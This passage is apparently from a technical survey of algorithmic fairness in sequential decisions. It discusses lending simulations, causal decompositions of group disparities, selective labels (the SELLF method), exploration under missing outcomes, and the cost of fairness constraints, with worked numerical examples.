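The result depends on how the method scores an improvement. In the experiments, the gain from raising a credit score from x to x′ is proportional to x′³ − x³, on the grounds that progress gets harder at higher levels. Before scaling, a rise from 6 to 7 counts as 127 and a rise from 1 to 5 as 124. Members of a group that starts with low scores therefore have to rise several levels to record the same gain as someone who rises one level near the top.

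Equal gains also leave the starting gap in place, so Lear and Zhang describe an extension that counts this gap. They imagine an earlier period in which both groups had the same distribution of scores, and treat each group's change since then as a gain or loss. If gains are measured in points and the groups are the same size, averages of 600 for group 1 and 500 for group 2 become a gain of 50 and a loss of 50 from a common average of 550. Group 2 then has to gain 100 points more than group 1 in the future for their total gains to be equal.

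The rule for fairness at each step is benefit fairness, which comes from *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023). It requires that people who would benefit equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it, whichever group they belong to. In lending, the benefit is the expected gain in qualification with a loan minus the expected gain without one.

Benefit fairness allows large differences between groups. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, doctors can't tell whose life surgery would save, but they know that the chance rises with the severity of the cancer, equally for men and women. They operate on everyone above a certain severity. Because the men are more seriously ill, 75% of them get surgery, compared with 25% of women. Among patients whom surgery would save, 87.5% of men and 50% of women get it. The policy still satisfies benefit fairness, because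 patients with the same expected benefit get the same treatment. Plecko and Bareinboim also suggest asking why the benefit differs between groups, since the cause may itself be discriminatory.

Read strictly, the rule also says nothing about people whose benefits differ slightly. A bank could approve everyone in group 1 who would gain 40 points and refuse most people in group 2 who would gain 50. Lear and Zhang's second method reduces this problem with a penalty that compares every pair of people from different groups. It multiplies the difference in their chances of approval by

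ε / (ε + difference in benefit)

With ε = 10 points, a pair with equal benefits has weight 1, and a pair whose benefits differ by 10 points has weight ½.

They tested both methods in three versions of the lending simulation. Two versions used repayment rates from real loan data and gave one group lower starting scores. In the third, both groups started with the same scores, but one group's scores were more likely to drift down regardless of loans. Both methods produced smaller gaps in expected gains than ordinary PPO, A-PPO or the long-term part of Hu, Lear and Zhang's method. The penalty for unequal gains alone had little effect on the bank's earnings. Adding benefit fairness usually lowered earnings, but in one version it also narrowed the gap in gains.

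### Following the effect of group membership through time

The bank, the environment and past inequality can each cause a gap in outcomes, so researchers use a causal graph to separate these causes. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In lending, group membership can affect the starting score and each decision. Each score affects the current decision, and both affect the next score. A path is a chain of arrows, and a path-specific effect is the part of an effect that acts through chosen paths.

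Hu and Zhang use such effects to define both kinds of disparity. The per-step measure is how much group 2 members' chance of approval would change if the bank treated them as members of group 1 and their scores stayed the same. The long-term measure compares group 2 with hypothetical people who start with group 1's scores but whom the bank treats as members of group 2 throughout. It is the difference between these people's approval rate in the final round and group 2's.

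The general version leaves out effects through characteristics that are legitimate grounds for a decision and that the bank's decisions don't influence. The per-step measure counts effects through characteristics that the bank has no good reason to use, such as a postcode that mainly reveals race.

To train a policy, Hu and Zhang simulate the population that the current policy would produce, retrain on that population, and repeat until the policy stops changing. They prove that the policy converges if decisions don't change people too much. This condition becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows, and they warn that it may be difficult to satisfy in practice.

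They compared their method with three models that treated the data as static. The table gives the results for 5,000 simulated borrowers over five rounds.

| Model | Accuracy, round 5 | Per-step disparity, round 5 | Long-term disparity, round 1 | Long-term disparity, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 91.7% | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 72.5% | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
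| Equality of opportunity | 81.4% | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang | 69.2% | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

Equality of opportunity kept the per-step disparity low but didn't stop the long-term disparity from growing. In a second test, which started from Taiwanese credit-card data, Hu and Zhang's method reduced long-term disparity to 0.003 after four rounds, compared with 0.433 without a constraint. The method was less accurate, at 68.7% compared with 81.6% without a constraint.

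The loss of accuracy may follow from the definition. Both measures concern decisions, so a bank could reduce them to zero by ignoring scores and group membership, without making the scores more equal. The method also had the true rules for how scores change, which a real bank wouldn't know.

Hu and colleagues later addressed both problems. They measured the distance between the groups' features, such as credit scores, and trained a neural network on historical data to simulate how people change. On two datasets, each with 10,000 people and ten time steps, their method was about as fair as Hu and Zhang's or fairer. However, they used the same network to test the finished policies, so the test wouldn't detect errors in the network's simulation.

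### When the environment treats groups differently

In Hu and Zhang's simulation, one group's financial status rose by 1.0 in every round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decided. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* proposes a test for such differences. An environment has "dynamics fairness" if group membership has no direct effect on the reward or the next state, so two people in the same state who receive the same decision have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to.

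A hypothetical example with three credit-score levels, 100 points apart, shows how the test works. Everyone starts at the low level. A loan moves a low scorer up one level with probability 0.5 in either group. Without a loan, the probability is 0.1 in group 1 and zero in group 2, perhaps because group 1 has better access to other credit. People at the middle level move up with probability 0.4, with or without a loan. The bank approves all low scorers in group 1 but only 40% in group 2.

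The direct effect of group membership on the next score is

Σ [E(next score | group 1, s, a) − E(next score | group 2, s, a)] × P(s, a | group 2)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. In the first round, 60% of group 2 are low scorers without a loan, and they would gain 10 points more on average if the environment treated them like group 1. The other 40% get a loan, which works equally well in both groups. The direct effect is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the environment is unfair.

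The formula can give zero even when the environment is unfair. If the bank approved every low scorer, for example, the result would be zero because nobody would be in the situation where the groups differ. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel.

*What Hides behind Unfairness?* builds this test into the InsightFair algorithm. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and plans decisions with a penalty for the gap between the groups' returns. If the environment seems fair and the groups are in similar states, it makes the same decisions for both. Otherwise it may treat them differently.

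The researchers checked the test in 64 versions of an attention-allocation problem with different rewards and 64 with different transitions. Its estimates were close to zero when the environment was fair and grew as one group's advantage increased. In an unfair version, InsightFair reduced the gap considerably and had a slightly lower return than a planner that ignored fairness. In the lending version, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a comparable return. However, the gap in that version is the difference in the bank's profits from each group, not in the borrowers' well-being.

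### Dividing a gap into three parts

Lear and Zhang ask how much of a gap comes from the policy itself. They compare the real policy with two imaginary ones. Under the first, the bank refuses everyone. Under the second, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but each step counts only the gain that they would have made without a loan. These comparisons divide the gap in expected gains into three parts:

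- The **direct policy effect** is the difference in what loans add to people's gains at the moment they receive them.
- The **indirect policy effect** arises because earlier loans have moved people into states where they gain more or less without a loan.
- The **spurious policy effect** is the gap that would exist if the bank refused everyone.

The table applies this to two rounds of the example with three score levels. All figures are expected gains in points.

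| Source of the gain | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Indirect | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Spurious | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 95 | 44 | 51 |

In group 1, a loan raises a low scorer's expected gain by 50 − 10 = 40 points. Everyone gets a loan in the first round, and the half who are still low scorers get another in the second, so the direct gain is 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. The first-round loans also raise the share of people who reach the middle level from 10% to 50%. Without a loan, people at that level gain 40 points on average and low scorers gain 10, so the indirect gain is 0.4 × 30 = 12. If the bank refused everyone, group 1 would gain an average of 10 points in the first round and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 in the second, or 23 in total.

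The bank's policy therefore widens the gap from 23 points to 51. Changing the policy can alter the direct and indirect effects, but it can only offset the spurious effect, which doesn't depend on what the bank does.

Here it can do so by approving every low scorer in both groups. Group 2's direct gain rises to 75 and its indirect gain to 20, so its total is 95, the same as group 1's. The direct effect is now −15 and the indirect effect is −8, which together cancel the spurious effect of 23.

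*What Hides behind Unfairness?* argues that an unfair environment makes unequal treatment necessary for equal well-being. In this example, however, identical treatment closes the gap in gains, because group 2, which has no other way to move up, gains more from a loan, and because the bank can lend to everyone. If the bank could approve only 70% of low scorers in each group, a gap of about 5 points would remain, and closing it would require favouring group 2.

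In Lear and Zhang's experiments, training changed the direct effect much more than the indirect effect. A stronger penalty for violating benefit fairness reduced the direct effect further. Benefit fairness makes the direct effect zero if the mix of possible benefits among the people the bank sees is the same across groups. If the mix differs, as in the surgery example, a policy can satisfy benefit fairness and still have a large direct effect.

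### What the data have to show

Estimating each part requires different evidence about what would have happened under other decisions.

| Quantity | What the decision-maker has to know |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of the environment | How both groups fare in the same state after the same decision |
| Direct policy effect | Each group's gain with and without a loan in every state where the policy lends |
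| Indirect policy effect | Each group's gain without a loan in every state that people reach under the policy or under constant refusal |
| Spurious policy effect | What happens to each group after repeated refusals |

A bank that has never refused applicants with high scores can't learn from its own records what happens to them without a loan. It would have to experiment, find outside data or assume an answer.

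All these methods also assume that no hidden factor distorts the comparison. Suppose loan officers approve applicants who seem to have good job prospects, but the data don't record those prospects. Some of the later rise in scores would have happened without the loans, but the analysis would attribute it to them. The extension that includes the starting gap further assumes that nothing influences both group membership and starting scores.

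Hu and Zhang's approach requires the correct causal graph and dynamics that stay the same over time. Even then, some path-specific effects can't be calculated from observed data. This happens when a path that should be counted starts with the same steps as one that should be excluded, because we can't tell from the data how much of the effect through those steps belongs to each path.

Testing these assumptions would require records that follow the same people through many decisions. Hu and colleagues note that common fairness datasets lack such records. They tested their method only on simulated changes, as did the other researchers who trace gaps to their causes.

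## Measuring disparity when rejected people's outcomes are unknown

Even records that follow the same people through many decisions lack some outcomes. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when the decision-maker sees them only for the people it accepts. Demographic parity can still be measured because it depends only on approvals. Equality of opportunity, accuracy parity and qualification parity all depend on outcomes, which most of the simulations so far supplied for everyone.

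### Why accepted people's records mislead

Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't guarantee a true gap of zero under any of the three definitions. With equality of opportunity, measuring only accepted people can't detect any disparity. The bank observes repayment only by people it approved, so the recorded approval rate among people who would repay is always 100% in both groups, however many such applicants the bank rejected.

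Suppose 100 people apply from each group. In group 1, 70 would repay, and the bank approves 50 people, of whom 45 repay. In group 2, 40 would repay, and the bank approves 20 people, of whom 18 repay.

| Measure | Accepted people only (group 1, group 2) | All applicants (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be repayers approved (equality of opportunity) | 100%, 100% | 64%, 45% |
| People who would repay (qualification parity) | 90%, 90% | 70%, 40% |
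| Correct decisions (accuracy parity) | 90%, 90% | 70%, 76% |

The groups differ on all three measures but look equal on each in the bank's records. An algorithm that minimises the recorded gap can learn to select similar people from each group without making the groups any more equal.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, trains a second model to predict whether each applicant would repay. Accepted people keep their real outcomes. Each refused person gets a predicted outcome, drawn at random using the model's estimated probability. The bank can then calculate disparity for everyone, but errors in the predictions distort the result. For qualification parity,

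observed gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average prediction error among its refused members. The error is negative if the model predicts too few repayers.

For example, suppose the bank rejects 30% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. The model is right on average about group 1's refused members, but underestimates the share of repayers among group 2's by 10 percentage points. If 50% of group 1 and 56% of group 2 would repay, the true gap is −0.06. The observed gap is

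−0.06 + (0.3 × 0 − 0.6 × (−0.1)) = 0

Of the 100 people in group 2, the bank refused 60, and the model misses six of those who would have repaid. Group 2 therefore appears to have 50 repayers instead of 56, and its lead disappears. If the bank had refused only 30 people, the model would have missed three repayers at the same error rate.

For accuracy parity, the distortion has the opposite sign, because predicting that a refused person would default makes the refusal look correct. For equality of opportunity, the errors multiply each group's approval rate by some factor. If 34 of group 2's 56 would-be repayers got loans, the true rate is 61%. The bank counts only 50 would-be repayers and calculates a rate of 68%, so it seems fairer to group 2 than it is.

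Valdrighi and colleagues divide the tolerance ω between two sources of disparity, the observed gap and the distortion. For qualification and accuracy parity, the true gap is at most ω if each source is at most ω/2, or 0.025 for a tolerance of 0.05. The limits are stricter for equality of opportunity, because a large error can also shrink the observed gap.

### Estimating errors from past approvals

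The bank can't directly measure the model's errors on people it refused, but it can measure them on similar people it accepted in the past. SELLF weights each accepted person by how common that kind of applicant is among people the bank now refuses, divided by how common such applicants are among people accepted under any earlier policy.

Suppose low scorers make up 80% of a group's refused applicants but only 20% of its past borrowers. Each low-scoring borrower gets a weight of 4, and each high-scoring borrower gets a weight of 0.25. If the model's error is −0.125 for low scorers and zero for high scorers, its average error among past borrowers is only −0.025. Weighting gives

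0.2 × 4 × (−0.125) + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0 = −0.1

which is the average error among the refused.

Large weights make this estimate unreliable because a few borrowers then represent many refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore add a margin of error, which grows with the square root of the average squared weight and shrinks as the number of accepted people grows. The average squared weight is at least 1, and is 3.25 in this example.

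The margin is too wide to guarantee the 0.05 tolerance in the paper's experiments. Even if all 500,000 training decisions in the lending test were approvals, split evenly between the two groups, and accepted and refused people were alike, the margin would be about 0.14 for each group. This figure comes from the formula in the paper's appendix, with a linear prediction model and 95% confidence. The distortion would be certain to stay below 0.025 only if the bank refused fewer than about 9% of applicants.

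The published proof also has a gap. It establishes a limit on how far the model can overestimate repayment, then uses this as a limit on errors in both directions. If the estimated error is −0.1 and the margin is 0.1, the upper limit is zero, although the true error could be well below zero. Adding the margin to the size of the estimated error would fix this, but would make the condition harder to meet. The evidence for SELLF therefore comes from its experiments.

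### Keeping accepted and refused people similar

SELLF uses these results to change PPO in two ways. It lowers the advantage when the observed gap is above ω/2, using the threshold term from A-PPO. It also subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective:

β₂ × [r₁ × average squared weight in group 1 + r₂ × average squared weight in group 2]

For equality of opportunity, the penalty also divides each group's rejection rate by the share of the group that appears qualified.

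The bank can reduce this penalty by refusing fewer people or by accepting more of the kinds of people it usually refuses. In the example, if low scorers rose from 20% to 40% of past borrowers and the mix of refused people stayed the same, the average squared weight would fall from 3.25 to 1.67. The penalty therefore encourages the bank to collect information about the kinds of people for whom its predictions matter most.

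After each batch of decisions, SELLF retrains the prediction model on accepted people's outcomes, again using weights. To save time, it calculates the weights from ten randomly chosen earlier policies instead of all of them.

Valdrighi and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β₂, in the lending environment with accuracy parity. Without the penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150. At β₂ = 0.1, the difference between observed and true disparity approached zero, and true disparity was lowest. At β₂ = 0.2, true disparity was highest because the bank accepted too many people. A loan to someone who defaults counts as a wrong decision, and the less qualified group has more people who would default.

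### How SELLF performed

The main tests used equality of opportunity for lending, accuracy parity for recidivism and qualification parity for school admission. Each cell shows the average true disparity followed by the final reward.

| Method | Lending | Recidivism | School admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 0.38; 1,625 | 0.09; 999 | 0.15; 1,220 |
| A-PPO (POCAR) | 0.37; 1,627 | 0.06; 839 | 0.14; 1,203 |
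| FOCOPS | 0.41; 1,627 | 0.13; 1,000 | 0.18; 1,162 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30; 1,630 | 0.12; 758 | 0.18; 1,211 |
| A-PPO with true outcomes | 0.05; 1,157 | 0.08; 920 | 0.12; 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03; 1,246 | 0.05; 991 | 0.12; 1,132 |
| SELLF with a cut-off | 0.05; 1,326 | 0.02; 956 | 0.14; 1,158 |

In lending, SELLF reduced disparity from 0.38 to 0.03 without data on refused applicants' outcomes. It made a profit of 246, 61% less than PPO's 625. Its reward was only 23% lower than PPO's because the rewards include the 1,000 that every method started with.

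SELLF also earned more than A-PPO with true outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute this to SELLF accepting riskier applicants, but riskier loans alone wouldn't explain a higher profit. A-PPO may have narrowed the gap partly by rejecting profitable applicants.

In the recidivism setting, no method finished with more than the initial 1,000, because a wrong release subtracts so much. SELLF was fairer than every method except its own variant, and it lost only 9. A-PPO had a larger disparity with true outcomes than without them, so the version with true outcomes isn't a reliable upper limit on what a method can achieve.

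No method reached the 0.05 target in school admission, but SELLF matched the disparity of A-PPO with true outcomes and raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate the most.

The comparison favours SELLF because A-PPO and ELBERT-PO had to use the accepted-only measure, which is always zero for equality of opportunity, so they had almost nothing to correct in the lending test. A-PPO with predicted outcomes would have been a closer comparison. Valdrighi and colleagues also trained each method only once for these comparisons. They repeated the evaluation ten times, but that doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

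SELLF did less well in some other combinations of environment and fairness definition:

- In lending with accuracy parity, its disparity was 0.07, compared with 0.04 for unconstrained PPO, which already had a reason to make correct decisions.
- In lending with qualification parity, every method had a disparity of 0.42, including A-PPO with true outcomes. Lending to people with very low scores would lower their scores further on average.
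- In school admission with equality of opportunity, SELLF reduced disparity from PPO's 0.27 to 0.04, but FOCOPS reached 0.05 and kept the same reward as PPO.

In recidivism with equality of opportunity, FOCOPS and the SELLF variant had no disparity because they granted bail to almost nobody.

### Why some uncertain applicants have to be accepted

SELLF's weights rely on overlap, meaning that any kind of person the bank might refuse now must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. If the bank has never lent to anyone with a score below 600, weighting its records cannot show whether such people would repay.

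A bank may never discover that its credit-score cut-off is too strict. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) showed this by simulating a bank with American credit scores. The bank made a profit if at least 70% of its loans were repaid. It first lent only to people above a chosen score, then used their repayment records to predict repayment for everyone. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending decisions, even with a sample of 10,000 scores. Strict starting cut-offs also led to demographic parity, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

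Retraining doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the bank starts above the best cut-off and its model correctly predicts every approved borrower's outcome. Many learning methods change a model only when it makes errors, so the bank has no reason to lower the cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a bank using such a method never reaches the best policy, even though that policy is a simple cut-off.

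The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. If the bank approves 10% of low scorers at random, it can count each approved applicant's outcome ten times to represent the whole group. Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest a policy that always approves people who seem profitable and gives everyone else a smaller chance the lower their predicted quality. A nonrandom rule, such as accepting every hundredth applicant, could serve the same purpose.

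In a test on American recidivism data over 200 rounds of learning, the cut-off rule did slightly better at first, but after round 100 the exploring policies had a higher average payoff, even counting the losses from exploration. The exploring policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The population in this test didn't respond to decisions, and the original data were probably missing some outcomes too.

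How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much weight future returns are given. Suppose testing a new kind of applicant costs a bank $50, with a 20% chance of discovering that they would bring in $30 every year from next year on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 30 × 9 = $54, so the test is worthwhile. At γ = 0.8, the expected benefit is only 0.2 × 30 × 4 = $24, so it is not. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studied a simplified case in which applicants have no distinguishing features. Under one objective, the best policy explored in the way Kilbertus and colleagues recommend, but the best policy for maximising the discounted return was very different.

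A bank can also limit the cost of exploration directly. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how far below the cut-off the bank may lend and how often. A fairness constraint may also provide enough exploration by itself. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026), the learner at first chooses between two actions by coin toss, and the constraint then ensures that it keeps trying both.

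To test how much SELLF depends on overlap, Valdrighi and colleagues refused everyone whose chance of approval would be below 25% and decided at random for the rest. With this cut-off, disparity in the main tests rose slightly in lending and school admission and fell in recidivism, so SELLF still performed well.

This is a mild test, however, because SELLF draws on records from its whole training history, and its early policies probably gave most people at least a 25% chance of getting a loan. A bank whose old records come entirely from a strict cut-off would have no repayment data for people below it. The old records must also still be relevant. SELLF lets people's scores change, but assumes that people in the same group with the same score always have the same chance of repaying.

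### When predictions are less certain for one group

If a bank has lent less to one group, its predictions for that group are less certain. Suppose it estimates a 74% chance of repayment for two applicants and requires 80%. The first estimate comes from about 1,850 similar borrowers and has a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points. The second comes from about 90, so its margin is 9 points. The second applicant's true chance could plausibly be above 80%, and the bank would learn more from lending to people like the second applicant than to people like the first.

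Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, compared five ways to handle this in simulated lending. The bank knew everyone's outcomes in the first quarter, then updated its model each quarter using only the loans it had approved. The methods differed in how they treated uncertain applicants:

- The basic method didn't explore.
- Random exploration gave loans to some applicants between clear acceptance and clear rejection.
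- Probability-weighted exploration favoured those more likely to repay.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration chose only from applicants whose margin of error included the cut-off.
- Counterfactual utility also counted the estimated results of loans that the bank refused.

None of the five methods had an explicit fairness constraint. The simulation could worsen the minority group's circumstances or record its incomes and outcomes inaccurately. When the recorded repayment outcomes were biased against the minority, counterfactual utility produced much smaller gaps between the groups. The main results suggest that this had little downside and that the other four methods performed similarly to one another.

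The results were less favourable in a wider set of simulations in the appendix, where no method was fairest under every kind of bias. Counterfactual utility ranked worst when the bank used a biased measure of income, and was consistently the least profitable. Probability-weighted exploration earned the most in nearly every case.

The formula for counterfactual utility may explain part of its cost. Lee and colleagues define a refusal as a loss if the person would have repaid and as a gain if they would have defaulted. Their training formula does the opposite, crediting the bank with the expected profit on loans it refuses. This rewards the model for raising its repayment estimates for refused applicants, which could help a group whose chances of repayment it underestimates but could also lead to unprofitable loans.

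The applicants in these simulations didn't change in response to decisions. The results therefore concern how a bank learns about a group, and don't show whether exploration would narrow a gap in qualifications over time.

### Missing outcomes in real lending records

Real records may contain too little information to fill in the missing outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined 9,780 loan applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, and 169 of them (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if they would all have defaulted. An earlier analysis had used a statistical correction for the refused applicants, but the new paper argues that the data can't identify what it was meant to correct.

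*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives two conditions under which records are enough to determine the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes, and every kind of applicant must have a real chance of acceptance. SELLF meets the first condition for decisions it makes itself, because it uses only recorded characteristics. A bank's old records may not meet it if loan officers also relied on impressions they never wrote down.

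Without the first condition, the data generally allow only a range of answers, but they can still be enough to find a better policy. For a single round of decisions, Liu, Molinari and Velez test whether an existing rule could be on the best possible trade-off under at least one assumption about the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct another rule that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates, whether or not the refused applicants would have repaid. This requires records of both repayments and defaults for every kind of applicant.

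## What reducing disparity costs the decision-maker

Reducing disparity cost the bank 0.3% of its reward in Wen and colleagues' loan simulation, but 61% of its profit when Valdrighi and colleagues had to fill in missing repayment records. Jabbari and Wang study what makes this cost large or small. They measure it by the price of fairness, the share of the best attainable utility that the decision-maker loses to the constraint:

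price of fairness = 1 − (best utility within the limit / best utility without it)

The limit requires that the groups' average scores differ by at most the tolerance α once the decisions have taken effect. If a bank could earn 100 without the limit and 90 with it, the price is 10%. The theorems concern the highest price over all possible cases.

### Four classes of applicant

Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by whether a loan is profitable on average and whether it raises the borrower's score on average. The table applies this sorting to the first lending example, with amounts scaled down so that the bank gains 1 or loses 4 on a loan and the borrower's score rises by 1 or falls by 2.

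| Class | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change | Chance of repaying in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rise | Above 80% |
| Investment candidates | Loss | Rise | 67–80% |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Fall | Below 67% |
| Extractive candidates | Gain | Fall | Nobody |

The last class is empty because the bank has more to lose from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, than the borrower does. If collateral cut the bank's loss to 1, the bank would profit on average from lending to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, including borrowers with a 50–67% chance, whom the loans would harm on average.

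### Why one round can be so expensive

In a single round, the bank pays for investment candidates but gets none of the benefit. The worst case, however, involves withholding good loans. Suppose two equally large groups start with almost the same scores, but repayment rises so steeply with the score that everyone in group 1 will repay, while the bank exactly breaks even on group 2. Each repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1, and each default loses the bank 1.1 and lowers the score by 1.

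All the profit comes from group 1, where each loan raises the borrower's score by one point. A loan in group 2 raises the score by only 0.05 points on average. If the tolerated gap is 0.1 points, the bank can lend to only about 15% of group 1, even if it lends to everyone in group 2, so it gives up about 85% of its profit. The bank's own loans would create the gap it has to avoid, by raising scores in group 1 much more than in group 2.

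The price can also be high when the groups are nearly identical, but only if the tolerance is extremely strict. Suppose 99% of each group has almost no chance of repaying, and the remaining 1% are like the people in the first example. The price is again about 85% if the tolerance is 0.001 points, but it is zero at 0.01 points, because loans to 1% of a group can barely move its average.

Jabbari and Wang also prove an upper limit on the one-round price in favourable cases, such as when lending to profitable members of the disadvantaged group is enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. Even then, the proven limit is above 87%.

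### Why the price can fall over many rounds

The long-run policy is to lend to everyone whose score will rise on average, including investment candidates. Their scores climb to the maximum, where everyone repays. Members of both groups end up at the same score, so the gap between the groups disappears. A patient bank with no fairness constraint would want the same outcome, since top scorers are its most profitable customers.

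Suppose an applicant costs the bank 0.25 per round for 20 rounds and then earns it 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the bank has made 80 − 5 = 75. No policy could have made more than 100, so the bank gave up at most 25% of the best possible profit. After 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives at most 2.5%.

Like the theorems, this calculation does not discount future profits. With a discount factor γ, the investment is profitable only if γ is above about 0.92. A bank with a lower γ would lose money on this applicant however long the programme lasted.

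### What the long-run result requires

The main theorem, for a bank that updates scores after every loan, rests on a long list of conditions.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Repayment rises with the score, in the same way for both groups | The same score can mean a good loan in one group and a harmful one in the other |
| The bank's break-even point is above the borrower's | The bank can profit from lowering scores |
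| The bank never lends to the unprofitable and degrading class | These loans lose money and push scores down |
| The advantaged group's lead comes from people worth investing in | Investment can widen the gap |
| Defaults are rare among everyone the bank invests in | Many people never reach the top score |
| Each success cuts the chance of failure by at least two thirds, and top scorers never fail | Defaults continue, and scores can fall back from the top |
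| The tolerance covers the lowest class's contribution to the average score, plus a margin β | The policy may break the limit, so the proof gives no low price |
| The horizon is long | Early losses make up much of the total |

The margin β is the minimum lead group 1 must have among people worth investing in. When all the theorem's conditions hold, the gap shrinks by at least β/2 with 99% probability, which can still leave much of it in place. A small β allows a stricter tolerance but requires defaults to be rarer.

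The formal version of the fourth condition is too weak for the proof, which works only if the lowest class makes up the same share of both groups. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 have a score of 80, and everyone else has a score of 0 and is in the lowest class. The group averages are 72 and 48, a gap of 24 points. This satisfies the written condition, which divides the investable people's total score by the size of the whole group. But once investment has raised every 80 to 100, the averages are 90 and 60, and the gap is 30 points.

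The limit on defaults is also hard to reconcile with investing in anyone. The limit is β divided by the product of the maximum score and a large constant. If β is 20 on a 100-point scale and the constant is 10, at most 2% of loans may default, but investment candidates in the example default 20–33% of the time. A borrower who defaults less than 2% of the time would be unprofitable only if a default cost the bank more than 49 times what a repaid loan earned.

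The policy in this theorem drops people after one failure. Even if each repayment cut the chance of default to a third of its previous value, about 34% of applicants who start with a 75% chance of repaying would eventually default and get no further loans.

A second theorem avoids the limit on defaults by having the lender give each person many loans before updating their score, so good and bad luck average out. With the example's score changes and 100 rounds, each person needs about 70 loans per round. The theorem also requires every expected score change to be a positive whole number. In the example, the only such change is +1, which means repayment is certain. Nobody can then be in the lowest class, so the gap can vanish.

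### What the experiments found

Jabbari and Wang tested how much the decision-maker loses in one round by limiting disparity, using synthetic scores and American credit scores of white and Black borrowers. The synthetic groups averaged 80 and 60 out of 100, the advantaged group made up 70% of the population, and the chance of success rose linearly with score from 0 to 1. The loss reached zero at a stricter tolerance in the synthetic data than in the credit data. But a success added only 2 points to a score, so no policy could narrow the 20-point synthetic gap by as much as 2 points in one round. The synthetic test therefore covers only tolerances close to the existing gap.

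The long-run test followed a million synthetic people for 100 rounds, with starting averages of 90 and 70. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than policies that maximised immediate profit, kept the expected gap within 0.01, or forced it to zero in every round. It did so even though success didn't rise as steeply with the score as the theorem requires. Jabbari and Wang did no long-run test on the credit data.

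The published settings for this test appear to contain a mistake. The bank gains 2 if a loan is repaid and loses 2 if it isn't, while the borrower's credit score rises by 2 or falls by 14. Lending would then be profitable when the probability of repayment is above 50%, but good for borrowers only when it is above 87.5%. This contradicts the paper's own assumption, and the two losses have probably been swapped.

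With the losses swapped back, a borrower who starts at 70 and follows the average path becomes profitable after about 16 rounds. By then the bank has lost about 26, or 13 times its gain from one repaid loan. It recovers this loss after about 34 rounds, a wait few banks would accept if each round were a one-year loan.

### Models in which the cost lasts

Investment is profitable in this model because a higher score makes a borrower less likely to default. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, but each person's chance of default stays fixed. The fairness objective that nearly closed the wealth gap yielded 4.91 million, about 35% less than the 7.50 million from pure profit-seeking. A small loss of profit can mean that the constraint changed very little. Penalising differences in approval rates among people who would repay reduced profit by less than 1% but left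 a wealth gap of 1,087, compared with 1,181 under profit-seeking. Under the three objectives based on equality of opportunity, 15–26% of each group never received a loan.

*Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* also found a lasting cost in its simulations. Over 200 steps, the policy without a fairness constraint accumulated the most utility. The long-term fair policy accumulated less, but its utility stayed positive, while policies that enforced fairness with a short-term view lost money.

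Mouzannar and colleagues show that the cost also depends on how an institution meets a constraint. Their continuous-time model of affirmative action assumes that the institution can tell who is qualified and maximises immediate utility under demographic parity. It can equalise approval rates in two ways:

- **Under-acceptance** means refusing some qualified people in the advantaged group.
- **Over-acceptance** means accepting some unqualified people in the disadvantaged group.

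Whether the institution loses less utility through under-acceptance or over-acceptance depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If it gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 4 from accepting an unqualified one, it chooses under-acceptance unless the advantaged group makes up more than 80% of the population. Suppose 80% of the advantaged group and 50% of the other group are qualified. If the advantaged group is 70% of the population, the institution refuses three in eight of that group's qualified members and loses 30% of its utility in the first round. If the advantaged group is 90% of the population, the institution accepts 60% of the other group's unqualified members and loses 16%.

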